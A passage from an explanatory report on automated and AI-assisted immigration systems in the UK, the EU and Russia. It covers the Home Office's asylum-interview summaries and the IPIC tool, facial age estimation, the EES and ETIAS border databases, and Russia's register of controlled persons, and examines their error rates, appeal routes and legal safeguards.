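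- Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and gives people a right to see and correct it.

This advice was written for a group that wants the tools suspended, and the barristers had only public information to work from. A judge might find the Home Office's safeguards better than they look from outside. The argument for disclosing the summary is still strong, because the claimant already gets the transcript and is the person most likely to notice what the summary leaves out. Sharing the summary would take some time and cause some disagreements over wording, but many of these would otherwise come up later, in an appeal.

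Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the government's own AI Playbook, under which departments should be open about the systems they use. Neither tool was on the public register of government algorithms in October 2026. The Home Office says it is completing the records retrospectively.

### What an appeal can correct

A refused claimant can normally appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge looks at the evidence again. As in Canada, the judge does not need to know that software was involved. If officials write in the refusal letter that the man in the example contradicted himself about the date, his lawyer can point to the page where he explained it. An appeal can therefore correct many of the mistakes that a bad summary causes.

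An omission from an AI summary is harder to challenge when it isn't apparent from the decision letter. A caseworker might write only that the account lacked detail, because the summary did. The claimant's lawyer can show that the transcript contains the detail, but has no reason to ask for the summary and cannot tell whether the caseworker read anything else. Claimants have a right to request their personal data, which could include the summary, but few will ask for it because they don't know it exists.

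Appeals are also unlikely to reveal a pattern. If the tool regularly dropped a certain kind of answer, such as corrections made late in an interview, each judge would see only a single careless refusal. Finding the pattern would require comparing the summaries from many cases, and only the Home Office has them all. The tool saves 23 minutes, but each appeal costs about £4,000, according to a newspaper report that the barristers cite, so a small increase in bad refusals could cancel out the savings. The government has also proposed moving appeals from the tribunal to a new body.

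Open Rights Group says the opinion opens the way for claimants to sue, but no case about either tool appears to have reached judgment yet. An inspection may come sooner than a judgment. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration asked the group for more information while choosing inspection topics for 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector has not confirmed that the tools will be included.

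### IPIC: choosing whom to act against

IPIC searches the immigration records of people whom the Home Office may want to remove and recommends cases for action. The results can include detention, removal and the loss of services, according to PPC Land, a technology news site.

The campaign group Privacy International learned how IPIC works after a year of information requests and a complaint to the data protection regulator. IPIC is probably a rule-based system, since the Home Office told the regulator that it belongs to its "Business Rules programme", though Privacy International calls it an AI tool. The rules remain secret. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that IPIC's data included biometrics, ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions.

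The Guardian also described a training manual under which officials could accept a recommendation by clicking a button and confirming that other systems were up to date. If they rejected one, they had to tick boxes for their reasons and write an explanation. Officials' reasons for overriding a rule can show where the rule is wrong, but requiring reasons only for rejections makes accepting quicker, which gives officials with many cases an incentive to agree. Requiring a sentence of explanation for either decision would remove that incentive but take more time.

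Privacy International complained to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), on 18 August 2025. The group's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* covers IPIC and a second tool, used to review the electronic tagging of migrants. The group argues that the Home Office has no clear legal basis for processing so much data, reuses data collected for other purposes and gives migrants no meaningful information. It also argues that human review is so limited that some decisions may in effect be fully automated, which data protection law restricts.

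Computer Weekly notes that the ICO can stop unlawful processing and that an earlier Privacy International complaint, about GPS tagging, succeeded. Privacy International had announced no outcome on IPIC by May 2026. In a separate freedom of information case, the ICO let the Home Office withhold parts of the IPIC documents to protect immigration control.

Someone selected by IPIC can challenge the action that follows, for example by asking a tribunal for release from detention, but the challenge will seldom cover how IPIC ranked the case. Suppose 1,000 people have no right to stay and the Home Office can remove 100 of them this year. If the rules select mostly people of one nationality, each removal may still be lawful on its own, and a judge who examines only that case will find nothing wrong. The unfairness is visible only when the 100 are compared with the 900 who were not selected.

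### Estimating age from a face

Many young people who seek asylum have no reliable proof of age, so officials have to decide whether to treat them as children. A wrong decision may put a child in adult accommodation or detention, or leave an adult living among children. Immigration officers make a first decision on arrival, and social workers carry out fuller assessments.

Facial age estimation uses a model trained on photographs of people of known age to estimate the age of a new face. In 2024 NIST reported that the best algorithm it tested on visa photographs was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best one ten years earlier. Newer products may do better on good pictures, but the age of someone who has just crossed the Channel in a small boat may be harder to estimate.

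An error of three years does no harm if a man is 40, but it matters a great deal at 17. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 × √(π/2), or about 3.9 years. The share of people whom the software would class as adults then depends on their real age and on where the Home Office sets the cut-off:

| True age | Classed as adult if the cut-off is 18 | Classed as adult if the cut-off is 25 |
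|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 25 | 96% | 50% |

With a cut-off of 18, the software would wrongly class two in five 17-year-olds as adults. With a cut-off of 25, it would avoid that mistake for nearly all of them, but would fail to identify nine in ten 20-year-olds as adults. As with a face-matching threshold, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. Taking more photographs would not help much, because a boy who looks old for his age will do so in all of them.

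Given these figures, the software could be used with a high cut-off to pick out people who are clearly adults, while social workers assess everyone else. It would then add little in the cases officials find hardest, which involve people aged about 16 to 20.

The Home Office has taken longer than it planned to introduce facial age estimation. In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that the technology could be fully integrated into age assessment during 2026 if tests went well. *AI facial recognition to check age of asylum seekers* (McKeon, 2026) reports that the Home Office gave Akhter Computers a £322,000 contract in May 2026. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* reports that the UK selected the face recognition company Cognitec, and describes a move into "operational use". That description seems premature,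 because Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Home Office planned more trials in 2026 and a possible rollout in 2027, though it has already published guidance on how officers may use the estimates.

The British Association of Social Workers expects AI age estimation to lead to "major safeguarding mistakes", Local Government Lawyer reports. Existing methods make mistakes too, and the borders inspector found in 2025 that the current system needed improvement, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*. A fair test would run the software on young people whose ages later became certain, and compare its errors with those of the officers who first saw them. A disputed age can also go to court, where an estimate from a photograph would be one piece of evidence among several. The Supreme Court held in 2009, in a case about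 councils' duties towards children, that judges must decide for themselves whether a person is a child.

### Proof of status that exists only online

Faulty records can also cause problems for people with permission to live in the UK. The Home Office has replaced most residence cards with the eVisa, an online record of a person's status. The holder logs in, obtains a code and gives it to an employer or landlord, who uses it to view the record on a government website. The eVisa system is ordinary database software that links records, and no learned model decides what the employer sees. If the online record is wrong or missing, the holder may have no other proof of status, whereas someone with a misprinted card at least still had the card.

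In March 2024 the Guardian reported, citing internal documents, that more than 76,000 people had entries in a Home Office immigration database with the wrong name, photograph or status. In many cases the database had merged different people's records, so one person's account might show another's picture. A merged record has the same effect as a false match, and it can leave both people unable to prove their right to work. Account holders can report an error online, but they cannot separate the records themselves. Until the error is fixed, an employer who is willing to wait can ask a Home Office checking service to confirm that someone may work.

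UK law automatically extends the immigration status of anyone who applies to renew it before it runs out, but the Home Office did not give these applicants digital proof of the extension. Cecilia Adjei, a healthcare worker, was in the country lawfully, but her employer suspended her because she could not prove it. She and a migrants' charity sued, and in June 2024 the High Court ruled that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by not providing the proof. The ruling applied to everyone waiting for a renewal.

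Most residence cards expired at the end of 2024, before everyone had a working online account. The Home Office let airlines continue accepting expired cards, first until the end of March 2025 and then until 1 June, so passengers whose accounts did not work could still board.

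## The European Union's shared border databases

The European Union links its databases on foreigners so that a border guard in one country can see what officials in the others have recorded. The Entry/Exit System (EES) has replaced passport stamps with a central record of when short-stay visitors from outside the EU enter and leave the Schengen area. This area consists of 29 European countries that have largely abolished checks at their shared borders. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which has not started yet, will screen visa-exempt visitors before they travel.

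Most of the EES is ordinary database software that applies fixed rules. The system uses learned models to compare faces, and ETIAS may use them to decide which applicants need closer review.

### How the parts connect

On a visitor's first trip, a border guard scans the passport, takes a photograph and, if the visitor does not need a visa, takes four fingerprints. The Entry/Exit System (EES) opens a file and records each later entry, exit or refusal of entry in it. EU laws passed in 2019 connect these files to other databases, including those on visas, asylum seekers and police alerts, through four shared parts: a search portal, a biometric matching service, an identity repository and a multiple-identity detector.

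| Part | Kind of system | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EES | Database with fixed rules | Records border crossings and counts days of stay |
| ETIAS | Screening rules, possibly with learned models | Will check visa-free visitors before they travel |
| European search portal | Search tool | Lets an official search several databases at once |
| Shared biometric matching service | Learned models, at least for faces | Compares faces and fingerprints across databases |
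| Common identity repository | Database | Stores names, birth dates, passport details and biometrics from several systems |
| Multiple-identity detector | Record matching, then human review | Links files that may concern the same person |

Suppose a woman got a visa under her maiden name and returns with a passport in her married name. Her fingerprints match the old file but her name does not, so the detector creates a yellow link between the two files, which an official has to review. The official can turn the link white (one person with a lawful explanation), green (two different people) or red (one person using more than one identity unlawfully). If the official misjudges the name change, other authorities can see a fraud warning against her even though the fingerprint match was correct.

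### One missing exit

Short-stay visitors may spend at most 90 days in the Schengen area in any 180-day period. To check this, the EES counts the days the person was present during the last 180 days, including the days of arrival and departure.

Suppose a Canadian enters Spain on 5 January 2027 and flies home on 14 January, after 10 days, but a fault at the airport keeps her exit out of the database.

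1. Her file now contains an entry with no exit, so the EES goes on counting her as present.
2. On 5 April the count reaches 91 days. The EES puts her on a list of overstayers that national authorities can consult.
3. On 20 April she lands in Greece. It is really her 11th day in the area, but the EES counts 106.
4. The Greek border guard sees an overstay. EU law lets officials presume that a visitor with no recorded exit stayed too long, but she can rebut this with credible evidence, such as a boarding pass.
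5. If the guard does not believe her, the refusal goes into her file as well. Once ETIAS is running, both entries will trigger a check when she next applies to travel.

The mistake also keeps her data in the system longer. The EES normally deletes a visitor's file three years after the last exit, but keeps it for five years if it has no record of an exit.

A traveller whose record is wrong can ask any of the countries involved to correct it, and one correction reaches all 29, which is an advantage over paper files in 29 ministries. But the mistake is hard to find before the trip. The EU's online short-stay calculator won't reveal it, because the traveller types in her own dates and gets the right answer.

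Missing exits were bound to be common at first, because the EES started in stages. Border authorities initially registered about 10% of eligible travellers, then at least 35% from 9 January 2026 and 50% from 10 March, according to IMI Daily's *EU’s Entry/Exit System Catches 4,000 Overstayers in First Four Months*. If a share p of crossings is registered, and a person's entry and exit are registered independently, the chance of a recorded entry with no recorded exit is p × (1 − p). This is 9% of trips at the start, 23% in January and 25% in March. Even at 99% coverage, it would be about 1%.

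Lawmakers had foreseen this problem. *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025), which allowed the gradual start, required authorities to disregard the automatic day counter's results until the phase-in ended on 9 April 2026.

### The British traveller and the 61 days

Michelle O'Gorman, a British woman who often visits Portugal, was leaving through Faro airport on 28 March 2026 when officials told her she had overstayed. She said she had spent only 61 days in the Schengen area and had the passport stamps to prove it. According to The Spanish Eye, citing the Telegraph, the officials would not listen and said she could not return to any Schengen country for 180 days. They gave her nothing in writing and did not mark her passport.

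She wrote to Gill Charlton, a travel journalist, and they sent scans of the passport to the Portuguese authorities. Within hours, officials in Lisbon confirmed the 61 days and said she was free to come back.

The Spanish Eye blames the EES, but nobody has published what the officers at Faro saw on their screen. A missing exit is a plausible cause. The system would have had to add at least 30 days to turn 61 days into an overstay, and one unrecorded exit before a month at home would have added that many. An officer could also have miscounted the stamps. If the officers relied on the day counter, they broke the rule against using it, which was in force for another 12 days.

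The lack of paperwork was as serious as the wrong count. EU law requires authorities to put an entry ban in writing, with reasons and information about remedies. She received no such document, so she had no decision to appeal against and could not tell whether a ban existed. She depended on a journalist who knew whom to ask.

### What the refusal figures show

eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the databases, publishes figures on the EES every quarter. In the first three months of 2026, border guards recorded 19,985 refusals of entry, according to eu-LISA (2026). The most common reason, in 7,202 cases, was that the traveller had not justified the purpose and conditions of the stay. In 4,353 cases, or 21.8%, it was that the person had already used up the permitted days.

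| Period | Refused entry | For length of stay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 31 December 2025 | 8,180 | 2,052 | 25% |
| January to March 2026 | 19,985 | 4,353 | 22% |
| Launch to May 2026 | About 30,000 | Nearly 7,000 | About 23% |
| Launch to a later date in 2026 | 43,728 | 8,739 | 20% |

The 2025 figures come from the agency's first annual report, eu-LISA (2026). The last two rows are running totals from the European Commission, the EU's executive, as reported in The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch* and *EES*.

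Headlines described these people as overstayers caught by the new system. That account is incomplete for the first two rows, because officials in those months were supposed to ignore the day counter and count stamps, as they did before the EES existed. Either most of these refusals had little to do with the new software, or officers were using a counter the law treated as unreliable. Some of the people refused had not overstayed. The Connexion notes that a traveller who has used exactly 90 days must also be turned away, and that the later total concerns people who would have exceeded the limit on their planned trip.

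Poland recorded 1,443 of the 2,052 length-of-stay refusals in 2025, or 70%. Ukrainians were the largest nationality among all travellers refused entry in both periods. Only 191 British and 158 American travellers were refused entry in the first quarter of 2026. These figures count refusals of entry, so they would not include O'Gorman, whom officials stopped as she was leaving.

In the same quarter, 978,940 people were exempt from giving fingerprints because they were under 12 or physically unable to give them, so the figure does not measure errors. The system can recognise these people only by face and passport. The EES logged about 17 million travellers in its first four months. If a guard had to search that many files by face alone, with a false match rate of one in 100 million comparisons, about 16% of searches for someone not in the database would return at least one false match.

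eu-LISA does not report how many overstay flags were wrong, how many refusals a court or ministry reversed, or how many records officials corrected. It left out overstayers altogether for both periods. Its reports on the months since 10 April 2026 should include their number, age and nationality, but a count of people flagged will still not separate those who stayed too long from those whose exit went missing.

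The EES could flag far more people for overstaying than actually overstay. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 overstays and the EES fails to record one exit in 100. Out of 100,000 visitors, 100 would overstay, and about 999 would leave on time but be flagged too. About 10 in every 11 flags would be wrong. If the EES failed to record only one exit in 1,000, about half the flags would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but eu-LISA could find the real ones by checking airline records and later border crossings for a random sample of flagged people.

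### The Commission's case

The Commission rightly called passport stamps an unreliable way to detect overstayers. Stamps smudge, officers put them on random pages, and a guard with a queue has to add up the days by hand. A complete digital record would also protect honest travellers from an officer's arithmetic mistakes. Biometrics make it harder for someone refused by one country to try again elsewhere with a different passport.

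In January 2026, Commission spokesman Markus Lammert called the EES "a very big step forward for the EU and our collective security" (The Local, *EU delays full rollout of EES border system over travel chaos concerns*, 2026). In May the Commission reported that about 800 of the first 30,000 refusals involved security concerns. That is under 3%, though even a few dangerous people would matter.

The Commission says the EES has prevented 43,728 people from entering. But border guards in the EU were already refusing more than 100,000 people a year before it started, for much the same reasons. To measure the benefit, the Commission would need to count the people whom the EES caught but passport stamps would have missed, such as someone whose fingerprints revealed a second identity. It would then need to compare that number with the number of travellers wrongly accused because of the system, which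 nobody has counted either.

### How ETIAS will screen applicants

ETIAS is for people who can visit without a visa, such as Britons, Americans and Japanese. They will give personal details and answer questions about their plans in an online form. The central system will compare the form with EU and international databases, with a watchlist of people whom police suspect of terrorism or other serious crimes, and with screening rules. If nothing matches, the applicant should get an authorisation within minutes. It lasts three years, or until the passport expires.

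The screening rules use risk indicators, which under the ETIAS law come largely from statistics about earlier travellers:

1. The EES and ETIAS produce figures on overstays and refusals, and officials look for groups with abnormally high rates.
2. The Commission uses these figures, along with evidence from member states and health agencies, to define the risks.
3. A central unit at Frontex, the EU border agency, turns each risk into an indicator, which can combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and occupation.
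4. The system compares every application with the indicators, and a match produces a hit.

Suppose 4% of young construction workers from one city overstay, compared with 1% of all visitors. An indicator that flagged this group would find overstayers four times as often as random checks, but 96 of every 100 people flagged would have gone home on time.

The 4% overstay rate could also be wrong. If the group mostly leaves by coach, through a land crossing that fails to record 3% of exits, a normal overstay rate of 1% will look like 4% in the EES. The bad records would then harm the people they describe and also make later applicants from the same city look suspect, even those who have never visited Europe.

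The ETIAS law forbids indicators based only on age or sex, and any indicator based on information that reveals race, religion or similar characteristics. The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board advises on how to apply these limits. It has five members, according to Frontex's *ETIAS/EES*: Frontex's own fundamental rights officer and representatives of the agency's consultative forum, the two EU data protection bodies and the EU's rights agency. The Board can make recommendations but cannot veto an indicator.

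The Board's guidance on discrimination treats nationality and place of residence as indicators to avoid, because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, by Statewatch, a civil liberties group that opposes the scheme, gives the Board's example of an applicant from Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American. A rule about Detroit would mostly affect Black Americans, even though the application form has no question about race. The advice is sound, but it conflicts with the law, which lists nationality and city of residence among the data an indicator may use. Without them, an indicator could use little except age, sex, education and job.

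It is still unclear whether a learned model will help to find the indicators. Canada's visitor-visa model derives its rules from past decisions in a similar way. According to Statewatch, eu-LISA has said that ETIAS may use AI, and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula has warned that "all options are open". In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems for setting the criteria used to screen airline passengers, partly because people could not effectively challenge a result that nobody could explain. The judgment concerned a different law, but its reasoning fits ETIAS closely.

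### After a hit

After a hit, staff at the Frontex unit check whether the data concern the applicant, which should remove many false matches. If the hit stands or they are unsure, the file goes to a member state's national unit, where an official decides whether to refuse the application. The official can ask for documents or an interview, and the process can take up to 30 days. By law, the national unit may never refuse someone automatically because of a risk indicator and must assess each person individually.

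The ban on automatic refusal is a better safeguard than Home Office caseworkers have for their AI summaries, because it is written into law. But the official still starts with a file that the software has marked as risky, and if the mark came from a group indicator, the file may contain no other evidence. The standard of evidence for clearing an applicant will matter more than the ban.

A refused applicant will receive the ground for the decision, the name of the authority that made it and information on how to appeal. The applicant must appeal in the country that refused the application, under that country's law. Someone in Lima planning a week's holiday in Spain might therefore need a lawyer in Warsaw if Poland refused the application. Most people in that position will probably apply again or ask for a visa, and under the law one refusal must not automatically lead to another.

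An appeal is of little use if the refusal letter says only that the applicant poses an "illegal immigration risk". The Canadian in the earlier example could easily respond by sending her boarding pass if she knew the problem was a missing exit record from January. In *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, Riehle (2025) summarises a 2025 note on remedies in which the Guidance Board called for clear reasons, access to the file and openness about decisions that rely on algorithmic profiling. National authorities are examining the note. If they follow it, applicants will be able to correct wrong facts. They would still find it hard to dispute a correct statistic about their group, because they cannot prove how they will behave on a future trip.

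Travellers whom a border guard refuses entry also have a right of appeal, and should get a standard form that states the reason. The appeal does not suspend the refusal, so they normally have to fly home before it is decided.

### When ETIAS will start

ETIAS has no launch date. In March 2025 ministers chose the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission (2025), but the EU removed that date from the official website in the summer of 2026. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, reports that a start before 2027 is unlikely because the EU wants the EES to be completely stable first. The Commission will set the date, with several months' notice, according to the current website.

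According to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*, visitors should apply for an authorisation during the first six months after the launch but can still enter without one, and for the next six months there will be leniency for people making their first trip since the launch. The fee will be €20, though some reports still give the original €7.

Legal problems could delay ETIAS further. In a March 2026 report cited by Statewatch, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the data protection assessment would not be ready and complained that the Commission had not issued legal guidance due in 2024. In a Belgian case before the Court of Justice, a human rights group argues that the national law on ETIAS defines security risk so broadly that officials could use travellers' data for almost anything.

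### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. In migration and border control, it classes four uses as high-risk:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessing whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk
- helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
- recognising or identifying people, except when checking travel documents

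Developers of such systems must test their accuracy, control the quality of the training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A public authority that uses one must assess its effect on people's rights and tell those affected that it helps make decisions about them. Those people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

The EU AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It therefore excludes the EES day counter, although a missing exit record can cause a visitor who left on time to be counted as an overstayer. ETIAS screening would be a high-risk use if it relies on machine learning. If analysts instead choose the indicators by hand from a table of statistics, the authorities can argue that the Act does not apply, and applicants would face the same rule with fewer protections.

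Border authorities also get exemptions. Developers and public users of high-risk systems normally have to register them in a public EU database, but systems for migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The official reason is that publicity could help people evade controls. This might justify hiding an indicator, but it is a weak reason to hide a system's existence. Two people must also normally confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, but national or EU law can waive this requirement at the border if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

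The EU's own databases have the longest exemption. AI components of the EES, ETIAS and the linked systems do not have to comply with the Act until the end of 2030, except for its bans, which still apply, if they are on the market or in use before 2 August 2027. In 2026 lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for most other high-risk systems, including those of national border authorities, from August 2026 to December 2027.

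Because of those dates, the latest ETIAS delay could mean that its AI components have to comply sooner. A component that enters service after 2 August 2027 loses the long exemption and has to comply about three years earlier. A developer could probably avoid this by supplying the component before that date, even if ETIAS itself started later. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to finish the software quickly, even though the project's data protection assessment is already late.

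### Why the system is hard to undo

The EU first proposed "smart borders" in 2013. According to VisasNews, it expected to launch the EES in 2022, then in 2023, 2024 and 2025. ETIAS was once due in November 2023. In proposals from 2016 and 2017, the Commission estimated that a revised EES would cost about €480 million, developing ETIAS €212 million and linking the databases €425 million. Given the delays, the real cost is probably higher.

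Governments continued with the project despite these delays. When the EES was not ready to start everywhere at once, they changed the law to let it start in stages. When queues grew, they used a provision that let border posts stop taking biometrics at busy times. That provision expired on 6 September 2026, and Brussels then informally allowed nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, to postpone full checks at busy airports with no new deadline (Corry, 2026, *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*). The travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" in December (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*).

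The pauses show that the EES's biometric checks are less entrenched than the system's cost suggests. Airports could stop taking fingerprints for an afternoon and still let people in, because guards could go back to checking passports. A government could probably drop the biometrics and keep the digital record of entries and exits.

Removing the record itself would be much harder because so much will depend on it. ETIAS needs EES records to identify people who have overstayed, and EES statistics for its risk indicators. The common identity repository holds EES identity data alongside data from other systems, and police can search EES files to investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. Each use has its own law and its own agency to defend it. ETIAS will also bring in money. If 30 million people a year paid the €20 fee, it would raise €600 million annually, which a future parliament would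 have to replace or do without.

Because the systems are linked, trouble with the EES is also delaying ETIAS for now. The delay gives the Commission time to deal with wrong records before they affect applications. It could publish how many overstay flags officials have corrected and let travellers see their own recorded entries and exits online. It could also keep EES overstay statistics out of the risk indicators until an audit has found how many exits are missing from the records. An officer still decides what to do about an EES flag, whereas Russia's register of migrants restricts listed people automatically. An officer who knew the error rate could therefore treat the flag with suitable caution.

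Passport stamps were the most important backup to the database records, but border guards were due to stop stamping short-stay visitors' passports on 10 April 2026, when the EES became fully operational. O'Gorman had used stamps to clear her name less than two weeks earlier. Charlton now advises frequent visitors to record every entry and exit and keep their boarding passes.

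## Russia: registers that restrict rights automatically

Russia has two registers in which an entry automatically restricts a person's rights, without a judge considering the case first. When the Interior Ministry lists a foreigner in its register of controlled persons, banks block most of that person's payments. When an enlistment office posts a summons for a man in the electronic draft register, border guards can stop him from leaving the country.

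As far as outsiders can tell, both registers work by fixed rules. Russia has also started a much larger database, the digital profile of foreign nationals. Human rights researchers say it uses neural networks to rate how trustworthy each foreigner is, but official documents support only part of that claim.

### How a foreigner gets onto the register

Parliament passed the law behind the register of controlled persons in the summer of 2024, a few months after the terrorist attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, which the authorities blamed on citizens of Tajikistan. The register opened on 5 February 2025. Its official purpose is to track foreigners who have no legal grounds to be in Russia. HSE's *Register of controlled persons*, a university's notice to its foreign students, gives these triggers, among others:

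- A visa, migration card, temporary registration, residence permit or work permit runs out.
- Officials revoke a visa or residence permit.
- Officials refuse to consider an application for refugee status.
- The person's Russian citizenship ends.

Visitors who do not need a visa, such as Uzbeks and Tajiks, can normally stay for 90 days in a calendar year. Some try to restart the count by leaving and coming back, but the ministry warned that this does not work and that overstayers risk being put on the register, according to Asia-Plus' *Russia’s interior ministry warns migrants about risks of using exit and reentry*. A migration expert said in Asia-Plus' *Russia approves rules for publishing data on illegal migrants* (2024) that two offences within three years may also put someone on the register. A computer can check all these conditions by comparing dates or counting entries, so the ministry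 does not need machine learning.

The ministry does not have to contact foreigners it adds to the register. It treats them as notified from the moment it publishes the entry on its website. Employers and others can search the site, but a search shows only whether someone is listed. Anyone who wants to know more has to ask the ministry. A migrant who does not keep checking may first learn of the listing when a bank payment fails.

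A listed person may not leave their region, move house, drive, marry, buy or sell property, open a bank account, take out a loan or start a business, according to Asia-Plus' *A tool of pressure, isolation, and repression*, which draws on an investigation by the BBC's Russian service. They also cannot enrol their children in school. They can still receive money, pay the state and withdraw up to 30,000 roubles (about $370) in cash a month. Breaking the restrictions can lead to deportation or prosecution. Many also lose their jobs, because an employer can face a million-rouble fine for hiring someone on the list.

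### Growth and the official case

By early March 2025 the register held 685,000 names, about one in nine of the migrants in Russia. In November 2026 Interior Minister Vladimir Kolokoltsev said it held 820,000, including 120,000 minors, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава МВД Колокольцев отчитался об успехах в борьбе с нарушителями-иностранцами* (2026). He said there were 6 million migrants in the country, so the register now covers about one in seven. Many of the children are listed because they came with their parents. Nearly 160,000 Tajik citizens are on the register, including about 25,000 minors, according to a Tajik deputy minister cited in The Times of Central Asia's *Nearly 160,000 Citizens of Tajikistan Listed in Russia’s Controlled Persons Register* (2026).

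Shortly before the launch, officials had estimated that 670,000 migrants were living in Russia illegally. Within a month, the register listed almost the same number of people, which suggests that the ministry filled it in bulk from existing records. If so, the ministry probably copied the mistakes in those records too.

Kolokoltsev called blocking bank accounts the most effective measure against people on the register. That is plausible, since someone who has ignored an expired permit for years will probably come forward once their card stops working. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, also said the register had proved effective, according to the state news agency РИА Новости (*Медведев оценил реестр нарушителей миграционного законодательства*, 2026). An immigration lawyer told the BBC that the official aim is to keep track of people the state cannot yet deport,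 for example because their papers are missing or a court is still hearing their case.

The published figures cannot show how much of the drop in crimes by foreigners came from the register. Kolokoltsev reported 20,000 such crimes in the first nine months of 2026, 40% fewer than a year earlier. But arrivals also fell by 10%, and police were raiding workplaces and expelling far more people.

### Wrong and disputed entries

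Meduza's *‘Tools of pressure, isolation, and repression’*, a summary of the BBC investigation, describes three people whose names the BBC changed or shortened.

Olesya was on the register because an "o" in her surname looked like an "a" on the migration card that foreigners fill in when they enter Russia. A clerk could have resolved this in a minute by comparing the card with her passport. Instead, officials threatened to deport her. After repeated calls and complaints, they found her file, admitted the error and told her to wait, but they had still not corrected it when the BBC published her story.

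Mirat, a student from Turkmenistan, was fined for riding public transport without paying, although he had a valid student pass. He appealed, but before a court heard his appeal, the Moscow transport authority brought the same case in a lower court and won. His record then showed two offences, one for the fare and one for not paying the fine, and he was added to the register. His university was preparing to expel him. The rule may have been applied correctly, but he lost his right to stay because of one disputed bus or metro ride.

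Arsen, from Kazakhstan, had lived in Russia for five years when his bank refused to transfer money to a friend and sent him to the Interior Ministry. He queued for three hours at a migration centre outside Moscow and came back the next day for fingerprinting and medical tests. He was taken off the register a few days later, but nobody explained why he had been on it.

Valentina Chupik, who runs a legal aid centre for migrants, said more than 30 people contacted her in the first two days to report wrong entries. Others had valid visas or permits and blamed database failures or dishonest employers. International IDEA's *‘Illegal’ migrant registry includes the names of one in nine migrants* (2025) concludes that many people are on the list by mistake or without cause, and describes appeals as slow, expensive and uncertain. These accounts show that errors happen but not how often. Even a 1% error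 rate would mean 8,200 people were wrongly listed.

### Why removals do not reveal the error rate

Russia removed about 160,000 Uzbeks from its register of controlled persons in 2025, according to an Uzbek diplomat cited in Fergana's *Russian Interior Ministry Removes About 160,000 Uzbeks from Controlled Persons Registry*. More than 70,000 of them had resolved their legal status. The remaining 90,000 or so were removed for other reasons, including leaving Russia on time.

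Most of those removed probably did what the register is supposed to make people do, so these figures do not show that 160,000 mistakes were corrected or that people can easily clear their names. The diplomat did not say how many entries the ministry deleted because they had been wrong from the start, and the ministry's categories may hide some of them. Arsen, for instance, was removed after giving fingerprints and passing medical tests. An official could record him as a migrant who had regularised his status, even if he had been in the country lawfully all along.

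Because of the removals, the register has affected more people than it now lists. Nearly a million people have been listed at some point, unless many of the 160,000 Uzbeks who were removed have been put back on it.

Anyone contesting an entry has to do so while under the restrictions, and a cash limit of 30,000 roubles a month makes it hard to pay both rent and a lawyer. If the ministry sent a text message two weeks before telling the banks, people like Arsen could go to a migration centre while their cards still worked. Some people would use the two weeks to empty their accounts and disappear, which is presumably why the ministry prefers to act first.

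Medvedev has conceded part of the criticism. At the October 2026 meeting where he praised the register, he also said that the procedure for adding and removing people needed improvement and that the register should not deter law-abiding foreigners whom Russia wants to attract, according to RT's *Медведев* (2026).

### The digital profile

Russia's digital profile of foreign nationals combines records from 15 agencies into one file per foreigner. President Vladimir Putin ordered it in July 2025. The government's rules took effect on 30 June 2026, and after five months of testing the Interior Ministry announced that the system was fully running on 1 December, as Life.ru's *Все данные в одном месте* (2026) reports.

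According to a summary of the rules by the consultancy Konsu Group (2026), the file covers border crossings, addresses, jobs, education, health insurance, cars, property, tax debts, offences and the coordinates of the person's actual location. Foreigners can look up what the state has recorded about them. Each agency is responsible for the quality of the data it supplies, so a person whose tax debt is recorded wrongly will probably have to persuade the tax service, not the Interior Ministry, to correct it.

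The stated aims of Putin's order were state security, public order and better migration policy. The ministry also says the profile will make it harder to hide information or submit false data, and easier for foreigners who obey the law to get public services. Both claims could be true. A shared file could have spared Olesya some trouble if an official had used it to compare her migration card with her passport, but it could also have spread the misspelling to her bank, employer and landlord.

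### Whether a neural network rates foreigners

*Digital Profile of a Foreign National*, published by Memorial, one of Russia's oldest human rights groups, says that neural networks in the platform predict risks and score foreigners for "trustworthiness" before they have committed any offence. The text, which introduces a report by the analyst Konstantin Troitskiy, also says that the register of controlled persons runs on the profile. In April 2026 Russia's Supreme Court declared a "Memorial" movement extremist, according to Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Paper on the Human Rights Situation in the Russian Federation* (2026). The label makes it riskier for anyone inside Russia to help check Memorial's analysis, but it is no reason to doubt it.

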